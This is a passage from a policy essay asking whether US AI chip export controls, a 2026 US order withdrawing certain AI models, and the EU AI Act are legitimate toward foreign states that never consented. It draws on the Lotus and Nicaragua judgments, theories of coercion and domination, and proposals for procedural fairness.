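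The European AI Act is easier to defend on equal treatment than the American chip rule of November. The Act applies to European and American developers on the same terms, while the chip rule favours American companies over their competitors in five countries. American officials could argue that export controls protect national security and apply to American technology, whereas European rules burden companies in a foreign country. Both rules do poorly on consultation, because neither gives the affected foreign governments a vote.

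### Proposals for a negotiated body

Some governments want to replace unilateral rules with shared ones. Singapore's proposal for a UN framework convention on AI safety addresses risk most directly. Meanwhile, Singapore is helping the United States carry out controls that Singapore had no part in writing. At the Canberra press conference, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and his Australian counterpart, Anthony Albanese, also called for more international cooperation on AI, according to the reporter Wong.

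China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He said the organisation would coordinate governance and help developing countries use AI. It would not necessarily set a limit on acceptable risk, and basing it in Shanghai would give China some of the influence it objects to the United States having.

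In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member, along with the scientific panel whose report appeared in July 2026. Neither can bind a government. The United States opposes anything stronger. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A treaty without the United States could set rules for its members, but it could not compel the American government to license chips or restore access to a model.

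### What governments object to

The responses fall into five kinds, and most governments have used more than one.

| Response | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Thailand promises to examine data centres more closely; Malaysia requires permits for moving American AI chips | The rule-making state can change its terms |
| Bargaining | Singapore seeks "trusted access"; the EU offers chip purchases and security rules | Favours states with something to offer |
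| Substitution | China promotes its own chips; Canada and South Korea pay for domestic computing or models | Slow, and usually dependent on American chips |
| Retaliation | China restricts minerals; the United States bans a former European commissioner | Costly, and open only to strong states |
| A negotiated body | Singapore proposes a convention; China proposes an organisation | Cannot bind states that stay out |

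Governments may object to the safety standard, to lost trade or to another state's right to decide, and each objection calls for a different remedy. Quick and reliable licensing would satisfy Brazil if its only complaint were lost access. If it objected to American officials deciding at all, it would still object if they approved every application. A government that thought the safety standard too weak would want a stricter rule, whoever wrote it.

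Singapore's statements on the chip rule are almost entirely about access and reputation, and the EU's statements in January 2025 were about access and status. China and the Group of 77 object to who makes the decisions, though they also want the technology. Only the American objections to European regulation discuss the strictness of safety rules at any length. Other governments have little to say about strictness when they respond to the chip controls, because the controls contain no general safety standard for AI models.

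A government may still have reasons to hide its strongest objection. On 17 November, the Thai vice minister was discussing expected American tariffs as well as chips, and a minister who needed a lower tariff might well have held back objections to the chip rules. Eight days later, the United States proposed tariffs on 14 economies, including Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand (IANS, *Singapore PM calls US excess-capacity tariff case 'misguided and wrong'*, 2026). Chen (2026), in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, argues that the chip rules matter more to Singapore's relations with the United States than the tariffs do, although the prime minister's tone would suggest the reverse.

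Anwar's remark is better evidence of pressure than a routine complaint at the UN would be, because leaders rarely like to tell their own parliament that they have no choice. However, he might have wanted the American investment anyway and found it convenient to say he had to accept the terms.

A government's actions usually reveal more about its views than its statements do. Singapore let American inspectors in, and China gave up mineral sales to American buyers. But an action shows only which of the available options a government chose, and a government that complies because it approves of a rule looks much like one that complies because it fears losing its chips. To tell them apart, an observer would need to see what the government did once it could refuse without losing much.

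## Whether the affected states have consented

Governments that object to the American and European rules often complain that they never agreed to them. In steps, the objection runs:

1. Only rules that a state has accepted can bind it.
2. The American and European rules govern conduct on the territory of excluded states.
3. Those states did not accept the rules.
4. Therefore the rules do not bind them.

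The third premise, that the affected states have not consented, looks true, since no excluded state has signed a treaty accepting the rules. Supporters of the rules can answer that buying chips or selling in Europe amounts to acceptance, but that depends on what counts as free agreement. The other two premises depend on international law.

### The Lotus judgment

The classic authority for the first premise is the 1927 Lotus judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice. In August 1926 the Lotus, a French steamer, collided with a Turkish coal ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish people. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a court sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France said Turkey had no right to try him. The two governments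 took the dispute to the Permanent Court, which ruled for Turkey.

The court agreed that the rules binding states come "from their own free will", through treaties or generally accepted usages. But it concluded that nobody may therefore presume restrictions on a state's independence. France wanted Turkey to show a rule permitting the trial, but the court looked for a rule forbidding it and found none.

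A state excluded from a decision can't show that the decision should be reversed by appealing to consent alone. Malaysia never agreed to the American chip rule, but the United States also never agreed to consult Malaysia before making it. If states are obligated only by what they consent to, Malaysia is free to ignore the rule and the United States is free to keep it.

The judges were evenly divided, and the president's casting vote decided the case. In dissent, Loder wrote that a state's criminal law cannot extend to what a foreigner does on foreign territory without infringing the other state's sovereign rights. Despite the judgment, modern textbooks still presume jurisdiction to be territorial unless international law provides a specific basis for extending it, as Krisch (2022) notes in *Jurisdiction Unbound*. But a state can have such a basis without the other state's consent.

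The objection correctly concludes that the chip rule does not bind the Malaysian government. The rule imposes duties on sellers and data centres, and Malaysia breaks no international law merely by declining to help enforce it. Singapore's prime minister relied on much the same point when he said that his country does not enforce American export controls. But a data centre that ignores the rule may still be unable to get more chips.

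### Laws about conduct abroad

Making a law about foreigners is different from enforcing it in their country. Kamminga's *Extraterritoriality* (2020) separates the power to lay down rules, the power to decide disputes and the power to ensure compliance. The Lotus court held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. But it left states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws at home to events abroad.

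BIS may therefore be allowed to write a rule about a Malaysian data centre, but it needs Malaysia's consent to send officers to inspect the building. Singapore gave this kind of consent when it offered to let American officials carry out checks, though it could withdraw it. BIS does not need consent to put a foreign company on the Entity List, because it can do that from Washington.

A state still needs some link to what it regulates. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* describes the test as a "genuine connection" and lists six traditional bases. A state may regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has effects there, conduct by or against its nationals, and conduct that threatens its security, which lawyers call the protective principle. Any state may also punish a few crimes, such as piracy.

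The effects doctrine draws heavily on the Lotus case. The court reasoned that the alleged offence had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish territory. Similarly, if a company trained a model on rented chips in Malaysia and used it to attack an American power grid, the United States would have a strong claim to prosecute.

The chip rule applies much earlier, when harm is only predicted and possibly before anyone has trained a model. According to Krisch, the effects doctrine remains contested, especially outside competition law. The protective principle fits BIS's national security reasons better, though Krisch calls the principle somewhat unstable.

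The foreign direct product rule depends on where a technology originated, which is not one of the six bases. Unless selling a Taiwanese-made chip in Brazil threatens American security, the sale's main link to the United States is the American tools used to produce the chip. In 1982, when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology, the European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality. An excluded state's best legal argument is probably that the rule covers sales without a sufficient link to the United States, and the state's lack of consent adds little to that argument.

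A government can weaken even this argument by staying silent. The Lotus court knew of no government that had protested against criminal laws based on effects, and it gave weight to that. In January 2025 the EU's commissioners disputed how the AI Diffusion Rule ranked EU member states, but not the American claim to control the chips. A government that wants to preserve its legal objection has reason to protest against the claim of jurisdiction, even while its companies comply.

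The effects doctrine also gives rights to excluded states. If a model made in California helps criminals shut down a hospital in Nairobi, Kenya has a good claim to apply its law to whoever was responsible. But Kenya may have no way to reach the developer's staff or money, whereas Turkey had Demons in custody. Krisch describes a general pattern in which many states have valid, overlapping claims and a few powerful ones set the rules in practice.

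### Rules triggered by the home market

The second premise fits the AI Act less well than the chip rules. Joanne Scott, a scholar of EU law, distinguishes extraterritorial law from what she calls territorial extension. An extraterritorial law imposes duties on people who have no relevant connection with the state's territory. In territorial extension, contact with the territory triggers the law, but officials consider conduct abroad when deciding whether someone has complied.

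The EU's emissions trading scheme for airlines is an example. An airline needed allowances for the whole of any flight to or from an EU airport, including the part outside European airspace, but needed none if it never flew to or from Europe. American airlines challenged the scheme. The *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-366/10* (2011), written by Juliane Kokott to advise the Court of Justice of the European Union, concluded that the scheme did not infringe other states' sovereignty. The court agreed in December 2011.

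The AI Act treats most foreign developers the same way. A company that offers a model in the EU takes on the Act's duties, and the AI Office can then ask how the company tested the model in California. The Act's rule on output reaches further, because it can apply to the São Paulo recruitment agency even if the agency's only contact with the EU is a German factory that uses its ranking.

EU courts have not set a firm limit on extending EU law beyond the EU's borders. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU* cites Scott's finding that EU law contains no presumption against extraterritorial extension. In a 2019 case about Google, the EU's top court declined to hold that the right to have search links removed always applies worldwide, noting that countries balance privacy and access to information differently. But it left member states free to require worldwide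 removal.

*The European Union experience of extraterritoriality* finds that the EU has mostly justified applying its rules abroad by interpreting the territorial principle broadly. Calling a rule "territorial" therefore does little to justify it, because a government can describe almost any rule that way if it accepts weak enough connections to its territory.

Some American measures have strong territorial links too. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended access in every country, but it was addressed to an American company. It is easier to defend under the law of jurisdiction than a licence requirement for a single Taiwanese-made chip sold in Brazil, because jurisdiction depends much more on how closely a state is connected to what it regulates than on how many foreigners are affected.

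### The freedom to stop trading

Supporters of the chip rules can avoid much of this dispute by arguing that excluded states have lost nothing they had a right to. On this view, no government owes another access to its chips or its market, so each may set conditions on that access.

The International Court of Justice (1986) largely supported this view in a case brought by Nicaragua. The case was mainly about American support for armed rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan ports. But the United States had also stopped economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar import quota by 90% and, on 1 May 1985, imposed a general trade embargo. Nicaragua argued that these economic measures together amounted to unlawful intervention in its affairs.

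The International Court of Justice said that a state may end its trade with another whenever it "sees fit", unless a treaty or another specific legal obligation prevents it. The United States and Nicaragua had promised each other freedom of commerce in a 1956 treaty, which either could end only by giving a year's written notice. The United States gave notice on the day it announced its embargo against Nicaragua. By twelve votes to three, the court found that the embargo breached the treaty, despite the treaty's exception for essential security interests.

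The court was more lenient about the other economic measures. It did not think the cut to Nicaragua's sugar quota went far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. It regarded aid as more voluntary, and noted that the American law authorising it made it conditional on the president's view of Nicaragua's conduct. A state therefore has a weaker complaint about losing a benefit that it accepted on openly conditional terms.

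For chips, the question is whether the United States has promised anything. World trade rules generally forbid members to restrict exports through licences, but the United States relies on their security exception. The court in the Nicaragua case did not consider those rules, which it treated as outside its jurisdiction. Singapore has a free trade agreement with the United States but, as far as its government has said, no specific promise about chips.

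The court also made clear that economic freedom and freedom from coercion can conflict. It defined unlawful intervention as coercion over choices that a state may make freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. President Trump's 2025 threat to restrict chip exports to countries with digital taxes comes closer to such coercion than a requirement to screen customers does, because it targets a decision about domestic taxation. Still, a legal challenge to the threat would be difficult, because the court did not find that an embargo on Nicaragua breached the general rule against intervention.

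The reply from freedom to trade is also weak because the court was discussing a state's own trade relations, whereas the foreign direct product rule also restricts trade between other countries, such as Taiwan and Brazil. Even if the United States has no duty to sell chips to Brazil, that doesn't mean it may stop others from selling them.

### Buying as consent

The remaining reply is that a data centre operator that accepts the licence conditions has consented to them. It could have refused, and it presumably accepted because it judged that the benefit of the chips outweighed the burden of the conditions.

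Even if the data centre has consented, it cannot agree on its neighbours' behalf to a higher or lower risk from AI. A government has a better claim to speak for them, but it may be under pressure, as Malaysia's prime minister suggested when he said his country had no other choice.

The philosopher Robert Nozick set out an influential test for such pressure in 1969. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises it in six conditions. Applied to chips, the United States coerces a data centre into refusing Chinese customers if it

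- wants the data centre to refuse them;
- communicates a claim to the data centre;
- indicates that serving them will have an unwelcome consequence, such as a loss of chips;
- is credible;
- gets its way; and
- gets it partly because the data centre wants to avoid that consequence.

A licence condition could look like coercion, but so could the terms of many ordinary sales. A shop, for example, withholds goods from customers who don't pay. Nozick therefore distinguished threats from offers. A threat makes the recipient worse off than some baseline if they refuse, while an offer does not. In most accounts only threats coerce, so whether a data centre that accepts a licence condition has consented depends on which baseline is used.

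Nozick considered two baselines for distinguishing threats from offers: what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. In one of his examples, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs a task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Where the two baselines conflicted, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, so the proposal is a threat.

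Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book on coercion remains a standard work, used a moral baseline to identify threats. In his view, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually because the other party would violate a right. A threat is coercive only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. Wertheimer accepted that different disputes may call for different baselines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*.

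### The same licence in two histories

Suppose an invented country could run data centres with American chips, and that under the licence conditions they would earn $80 million a year.

In one case, a country has no data centres and nobody has promised it chips. If it refuses the licence conditions, it still earns nothing from data centres. Refusing leaves it no worse off than it would normally have been or had a right to be, so the licence is an offer. Accepting it looks like real consent, even if the seller uses its strong position to demand a lot.

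In the other history, American companies have sold chips to the country freely for ten years, and the country has built power stations and data centres that earn $100 million a year. The United States then imposes the same licence conditions. If the country refuses them, its chips gradually become outdated and this income falls to $20 million a year.

| | Chips never promised | Industry built on open supply |
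|---|---|---|
| Yearly income before the conditions | $0 | $100 million |
| If the country accepts | $80 million | $80 million |
| If it refuses | $0 | $20 million |
| Nozick's test | Offer | Threat |
| Wertheimer's test | Offer | Threat if the United States owed it continued supply; otherwise an offer |

The second country is under threat because refusing would take away something it already had. The size of the incentive can't explain why it seems to be the one under threat, since it gains only $60 million by accepting instead of refusing, while the first country gains $80 million.

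Nozick discussed a similar case, in which a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands an unpleasant task as well. The supplier never had a duty to sell, but Nozick considered the new demand a threat because the addict prefers the usual terms. It might not be a threat under a stricter view that compares the demand only with what the supplier is morally required to do. The Nicaragua judgment supports the stricter view in law, since it protects expected trade only where there is a legal commitment.

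Both approaches face objections. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, cites the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's point that a baseline of past behaviour would turn any price rise into a threat. If the buyer can get a better price elsewhere, the new price is merely unattractive. A purely moral baseline, by contrast, can miss coercion. Zimmerman borrows an example from Daniel Lyons of a donor who has funded a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and the demand is just, but the donor is still coercing the college.

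Even if a licence condition on AI exports would make everyone safer, that doesn't show that the buyer accepted it freely. It may show that the pressure on the buyer was justified, but that is a different defence from consent.

Coercion does not always invalidate consent. Kiener, in *Coercion*, gives the example of someone who consents to a contract under threat of having their windows broken. The threat may be wrongful but too minor to invalidate the contract, since the person could refuse and claim compensation. Threatening a data centre with a small extra reporting duty would probably not invalidate its consent either.

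### Chips, models and European customers

For chips, much depends on when a country invested. Brazil's planned AI supercomputer resembles the first history, because the government has yet to buy the hardware. An established Malaysian data centre is closer to the second history. The owner has the strongest complaint if it built the business on renting computing power to Chinese companies, which BIS had long said was not an export. An owner who invested after the first AI chip controls of October 2022, or after the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, had more warning that the terms could change.

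Most buyers have no large-scale substitute for American chips, so refusing is rarely a reasonable choice for an established industry. Zimmerman's own theory also gives a reason to doubt consent where the industry is new. He imagines an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island. If the employer has also stopped people from building boats to leave, Zimmerman would judge the offer against what the person could have had without that interference.

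Suppose the country in the first history could have earned $90 million a year with chips designed in Singapore, but American rules stopped a Taiwanese factory from making them. The American licence would be worth $10 million a year less than that alternative, and Zimmerman would call it a coercive offer. He would not call it coercive if the Singaporean chips would have earned only $50 million a year.

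American officials could answer that the factory depends on American technology, so there would be no Singaporean chips without the United States. The disagreement is then about whether selling someone a tool gives the seller's government a lasting say over what the tool is used to make. If it does, the controls only withhold American help; otherwise, they resemble the ban on boats.

Models raise a different problem. The June order withdrew Fable 5 without offering foreign users any terms to accept or refuse. They could have done nothing to keep their access, so the withdrawal was neither a threat nor an offer to them, and they cannot have consented to it by buying the product.

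When Fable 5 returned with a stricter safeguard, foreign users were reasonably free to accept or reject the new terms. The model had been public for only three days before the order, so few could have built a business on it, and most could use another company's model or wait for a comparable open-weight one. A cybersecurity agency such as ENISA has fewer alternatives because it needs to examine the particular model that attackers might use.

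Whatever a model's customers accept, a Kenyan hospital that criminals attack with it has not consented to the risk.

The case for consent is strongest for the EU market. A developer that rejects the AI Act loses its European sales but keeps its chips, its model and its other customers. It also had time to prepare, since the Commission published its first draft in April 2021 and the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The rules for those models were added after that draft, so their developers had less warning. A company that depended heavily on European customers before the rules came might have no reasonable alternative, but for a new entrant the Act is much closer to an offer it can decline.

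That makes the developer's consent credible, but it doesn't mean the developer's country has consented to the rules. If a Brazilian company accepts the Act and gives all its users the European version of its model, people in Brazil get safeguards that their government did not choose. Brazil's parliament could still require stricter tests for models sold in Brazil, whatever the EU decides, but it could not grant a Brazilian data centre an American chip licence.

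## Whether the rules can be legitimate without consent

Countries that never agreed to the American and European rules haven't agreed to unregulated AI either. If no government made rules, developers would release whatever they chose, and people in Kenya or Brazil would face the danger without having agreed to it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kenya would accept at most a 0.1% yearly chance of a global AI catastrophe, while Brazil, which expects to gain more from AI, would accept 1%. A developer wants to publish the weights of a model that brings a 0.5% yearly chance, a risk both countries would bear. If publishing needs everyone's consent, Kenya can block it and Brazil goes without the model. If a ban needs everyone's consent, Brazil can block the ban and Kenya faces five times the risk it would accept. Either way, one country ends up with a decision it rejected, and which country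 depends on whether publishing or restricting needs consent.

Consent therefore can't be the only test of legitimacy, which is the right to make rules that others have reason to respect. Somebody has to decide, but supporters of the American and European rules still need to show why it should be whoever controls the chips. American officials have this power because of where certain companies developed, which is no evidence that they judge the danger well or care much about Kenyan lives.

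The argument from imposed risk supports only rules that reduce the risk, and it is strongest when a state restrains its own companies. When the US government withdrew Fable 5, it stopped an American company from possibly endangering foreigners, and a state needs little permission from others to stop its own companies from harming them. The licence requirement for a Malaysian data centre is much harder to defend this way, because the data centre's American competitors are exempt.

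Supporters could add that the burdens differ in kind, because a company can be compensated for getting its chips late, but people who die in an AI-assisted attack can't be. This is a good reason to be cautious when the danger is uncertain, but it doesn't settle how cautious to be. Restrictions can also lead to deaths, for example if a hospital's security team can't use the model that would have found a flaw in its software.

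### The trouble with unanimity

International lawyers debated whether rules need consent long before AI. *Against Consent* (Guzman 2012) argues that international law relies far too heavily on it. If every affected state can block a new rule, the only rules that pass will be Pareto improvements, which make some states better off and none worse off. A rule whose total gains exceed its total losses, known as a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, will fail if it harms even one state, unless the winners can agree to pay the losers.

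Suppose a safety rule would cost the country that hosts the main developers $10 billion a year and save other countries $30 billion. The world would gain $20 billion, but the host would refuse. Both sides would gain if the others paid the host between $10 billion and $30 billion, but such bargains get harder as the number of countries grows. Guzman gives the example of trade, where 23 states negotiated the original world agreement after the Second World War. By 2012 its successor had 153 members, and a round of talks that began in 2001 was still stalled.

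The need for consent also favours whoever is already causing the harm. An upriver state may pollute until it agrees to stop, so the downriver state has to persuade or pay it. A state's right to refuse a treaty also doesn't protect it from what other states agree among themselves. The members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, all consented to its practices, which harm most other countries.

Guzman wants international organisations and tribunals to issue more soft law, meaning recommendations and codes that do not formally bind anyone, and he wants states to come under more pressure to follow it. He does not conclude that powerful states should make the rules. His own reasoning suggests that it matters who makes them, because a state acting alone counts mainly its own gains and losses. If a chip rule brought the United States $10 billion in security and cost foreign buyers $30 billion, the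 United States would have reason to adopt it although the world would lose $20 billion. An international organisation could make the same mistake, but the losing states would at least be represented.

The law professor Samantha Besson defends a larger role for consent in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (2016). She starts from the fact that democracies reasonably disagree about what the law should be, and argues that requiring each democracy's consent gives its people an equal voice. In her account, consent works as an exception that a democracy can use to stay out of a rule, not as the source of international law's authority. Consent also has to be free, fair and informed. Brazil's voters could use this exception against a UN limit on AI, but they can't opt out of an American chip licence.

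Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, accepts that consent is supposed to protect weak states from domination but doubts that it does, because a state's freedom to refuse rules is worth much less when every other state has the same freedom. A small country's independence depends on powerful countries accepting limits on what they may do to it, and they can refuse. She would therefore make some basic rules binding on every state, whether or not it agrees. On this view, Malaysia's main problem is that no such rule limits how the United States may use its control over chips, and more power to refuse treaties would not solve it.

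### Who should have a say

Perhaps legitimacy depends on including the people a decision affects. Nobody can know who those people are until the decision is made, because a different decision would affect different people. In a 2007 article on "all affected interests", the political theorist Robert Goodin therefore argued that everyone whom any possible decision might affect should have a vote, which for most important decisions means nearly everyone in the world. Since this is impractical, he also considered second-best arrangements, such as compensating outsiders whom a decision harms.

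His principle fits catastrophic AI risk unusually well, because a catastrophe could reach anyone. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so they would have about 4% of the votes in a worldwide vote on when to withdraw a dangerous model. Compensation fits much worse, because it could work for a data centre that loses a contract but not after a disaster that kills the claimants or bankrupts whoever should pay them.

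The best-known objection to the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it comes from Robert Nozick. He imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will deeply affect all four, but they should not get a vote, because the decision is hers. American officials could likewise argue that decisions about American technology are theirs. This defence is reasonable when a company decides to stop selling a model. It is weaker when the United States forbids a sale between Taiwan and Brazil, and it fails when the decision is how much danger to impose on Kenyans, because nobody has a right to decide that.

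Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, is concerned with domination, by which he means being subject to unchecked power, even if nobody uses it. His standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes but could at any time, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood. Law can restrain people without dominating them if they can effectively control the lawmakers.

When Commerce Secretary Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, he kept the right to change the list. In Pettit's terms, the organisations on it were still under his power, however well he treated them. Foreign governments can be in a similar position even while they keep their chips. For example, dependence already constrains a Thai minister who softens her public criticism because her country needs licences.

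Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of Pettit's main critics, reply that what matters is how likely the powerful are to interfere. A Brazilian investor would care whether the chance of losing access next year was 1% or 50%, and Pettit's theory can seem to treat the two alike. Other critics point out that domination is almost impossible to eliminate, because any large enough group could band together against someone. But probability doesn't capture the whole complaint, because a country may keep the chance of losing its chips at 1% only by never annoying Washington.

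Companies can also dominate people in other countries. Before the June order, Anthropic decided which foreign authorities could examine its strongest model. A law that made such companies publish their criteria and answer to a regulator could reduce their unchecked power over people abroad, even if another country's parliament passed it.

### Benefits, integrity and information

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane (2006), offers a more practical standard that falls between requiring every state's consent and requiring a world democracy. A legitimate institution has a right to rule, which means that others have some reason to respect its rules even when they think a particular rule is mistaken. That reason must be something other than agreement with the rule or fear of the penalty.

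They reject state consent as the test because many governments don't represent their people and so have no authority to lend. They also doubt that a weak state's consent is voluntary when staying out of an institution would cost it a great deal. But they presume that an institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. An institution should also meet three conditions:

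- it does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights;
- it provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better; and
- its conduct matches its stated goals and procedures.

Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these conditions, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest checking whether it gives outsiders the information they would need to judge. If it persistently withholds that information, Buchanan and Keohane would presume it illegitimate for that reason alone. They also want institutions to justify controversial policies publicly and to let critics challenge whom the officials answer to. In their example, the World Bank has long been accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors.

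BIS's accountability is similarly lopsided, because it answers to Congress and the president, and a Malaysian data centre owner cannot vote for either. BIS has also published no country-by-country evidence for its November list, though the rule is only weeks old, so it is too early to call the omission persistent. The preference for American-owned companies raises a question of integrity. BIS says the licences are meant to prevent diversion, but American ownership does not guarantee where chips end up, although it does make a company easier to punish.

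Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies that states set up together, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), so applying their standard to one government's agency stretches it. But they also observe that weak states generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from powerful states dominating them. That is a good reason to apply the standard anyway, since it would be odd to demand less of a government acting alone than of an organisation where the affected states at least have seats.

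Critics object that a standard of this kind is hard to apply. Comparative benefit is the hardest part to apply to AI, since nobody can yet measure how much a chip rule or a safety test reduces the chance of a catastrophe. A government and its critics could both accept the standard and still disagree about whether a rule meets it. The information test is easier to apply, because anyone can check whether BIS has published its evidence.

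### What a state owes to foreigners

Most of these standards would require new institutions, but the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti places a duty on existing states instead. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2011), he argues that each state holds its power in trust for humanity as well as for its own citizens. It should therefore consider foreigners' interests when its policies may affect them, even if no treaty requires it. In a 2013 article of the same title, he writes that sovereignty used to resemble owning a large estate cut off by rivers or deserts, but now resembles owning a small apartment in a crowded high-rise.

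The idea has since gained some judicial support. In 2025 the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" when discussing fairness between generations in an advisory opinion on climate change. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, argues that the opinion supports his theory because it rejects the view that governments' responsibilities are purely domestic. Applying the opinion to AI means arguing by analogy from greenhouse gases, much as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues by analogy from other environmental harms.

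Trusteeship has an ugly history because empires claimed to hold conquered peoples in trust while exploiting them. In Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013), Benvenisti answers that his version gives foreigners a voice in a state's decisions and does not license that state to intervene in their affairs. A government could therefore cite his theory as a reason to hear other countries before restricting chip exports to them, but not to justify running their data centres for their own good.

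The duty to consider foreigners is still weak if only the state does the considering. BIS could write a paragraph about the effects on Malaysia, conclude that American security matters more, and issue the same rule. This is the main reason to combine trusteeship with procedures that others can check.

Within a democracy, officials who make detailed rules usually have to give reasons, let affected people comment and face review by a court. *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005) reports that versions of these duties were spreading to international bodies, and to national regulators whose decisions affect people abroad. It adds a requirement of proportionality, meaning that a measure should suit its purpose and restrict people no more than it has to.

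A dispute about shrimp shows that a duty to hear affected countries can change how a government applies a trade rule without forcing it to drop the rule. The United States had banned shrimp imports from countries whose protection of sea turtles it considered inadequate. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 its appeal judges found that the United States had given the affected countries no "formal opportunity to be heard", and ruled against the way it had applied the ban. The United States kept the ban, but negotiated more seriously and made its requirements more flexible. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001.

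So the United States could lawfully use its market to protect turtles abroad, once its procedure was fair enough. In *The Law of Strangers*, Benvenisti and Shlomo Agon (2017) found that this kind of concern for outsiders had played a significant role in WTO rulings since 1995. Chip controls are harder to challenge at the WTO because the United States relies on the security exception, and the WTO has had no working appeal body since 2019.

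The shrimp case also illustrates the main criticism of this approach. Chimni's *Cooption and Resistance* (2005), written from a Third World perspective, argues that better procedures may make unjust laws look legitimate unless the content of the laws also changes. Malaysia got a fairer hearing but still had to protect turtles as the United States required. Xavier, another critic, points out that colonial governments in North America used administrative law to help settlers take over the land, so orderly procedure doesn't guarantee justice. Kingsbury and colleagues worry that their approach could strengthen whoever already has power. But they think it could also give weak states specific failures to complain about, and Chimni agrees that it may be a useful tool for change.

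### One checklist for three measures

The theories differ on who should decide but overlap on what a fair decision-maker would do. The table applies six tests drawn from the theories to the November 2026 chip rule, the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the EU's AI Act.

| Test | Chip rule | June order | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Three days, or 90 for existing services to Chinese customers | None | Over four years from the first draft to the first duties for general-purpose models |
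| A hearing for foreigners | Written comments, after the rule took effect | None | Comments before adoption; companies can answer before a fine |
| Published reasons | General reasons, but no evidence for each country | None in the letter; partial explanations later | Yes, in the text of the law |
| Independent review | Very limited | A lawsuit, but no ruling before the order ended | EU courts |
| Equal treatment of home and foreign companies | No | No | Yes |
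| A path to removal | None stated for a listed country | None stated, though the order ended after 18 days | A developer can contest its model's classification |

According to Morrison Foerster, comments on the chip rule are open until 19 January 2027, by which time the licence requirement for buyers in the five countries will have been in force for two months. Some shipments that were already on their way qualify for a conditional 30-day exception.

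Late comments sometimes change the rules. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to public comments when it refined its October 2022 chip controls a year later. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the agency also changed its rules for chip factories in response to public requests, and the changes helped factories and chip packagers comply with the controls. But companies with American lawyers and a place in the chip supply chain can probably influence BIS much more easily than a university in Indonesia can.

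The 2018 export control law exempts BIS from the statute under which American agencies must normally invite comments and courts can review their reasoning. A court could still hear a claim that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A foreign government unhappy with its listing would have to rely mostly on diplomacy.

The BIS summary of the rule describes how the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, but it doesn't describe a procedure for removing them. Foreign companies on the Entity List, by contrast, can formally apply for removal.

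The June order did worst on almost every test. Urgency excuses some of this, because if officials really believed that attackers could soon unlock Fable 5, they couldn't have waited for comments from other countries. Kingsbury and colleagues note that domestic law also commonly sets lower standards for national security. But urgency doesn't explain why the letter gave no reasons, or why only American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June.

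The AI Act did best, partly because nothing in it depended on surprise. Foreign companies and trade associations could comment on the draft in 2021. The Commission must give a developer a chance to respond before fining it, and the developer can then challenge the fine in court. If the Commission itself has classified a model as having systemic risk, the developer can request a reassessment after six months.

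Foreign governments may have some access to EU courts too. In 2021 the EU's top court allowed Venezuela to challenge EU sanctions that included bans on exports to it, though Venezuela lost the case two years later. It is doubtful that another government could challenge the AI Act, because the Act regulates companies and does not single out any country.

The Act still gives people outside the EU no vote, and its Code of Practice aims to protect people in the EU. A Kenyan could reasonably object that the EU's procedure, though excellent, considered other people's interests. A high score on the checklist makes a rule easier to respect but doesn't measure how much danger the rule removes. The June order might have been the most useful of the three if judged only by its effect on risk.

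### Repairs short of a treaty

The United States and the EU could meet many of these objections by changing their own rules, without a new treaty, though each change would require them to give something up.

BIS could invite comments before a rule takes effect, but smugglers would hurry to ship chips first. At the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, about 79,000 H100 equivalents would reach China illegally in 60 days, and a public warning might increase that. That figure overstates how much smuggling the delay would allow, since the November rule won't stop all smuggling and the five countries aren't the only routes. BIS could instead let a rule take effect at once but expire after six months unless BIS had replied to the comments. That would avoid the rush, but it would take staff time, and BIS might miss the deadline.

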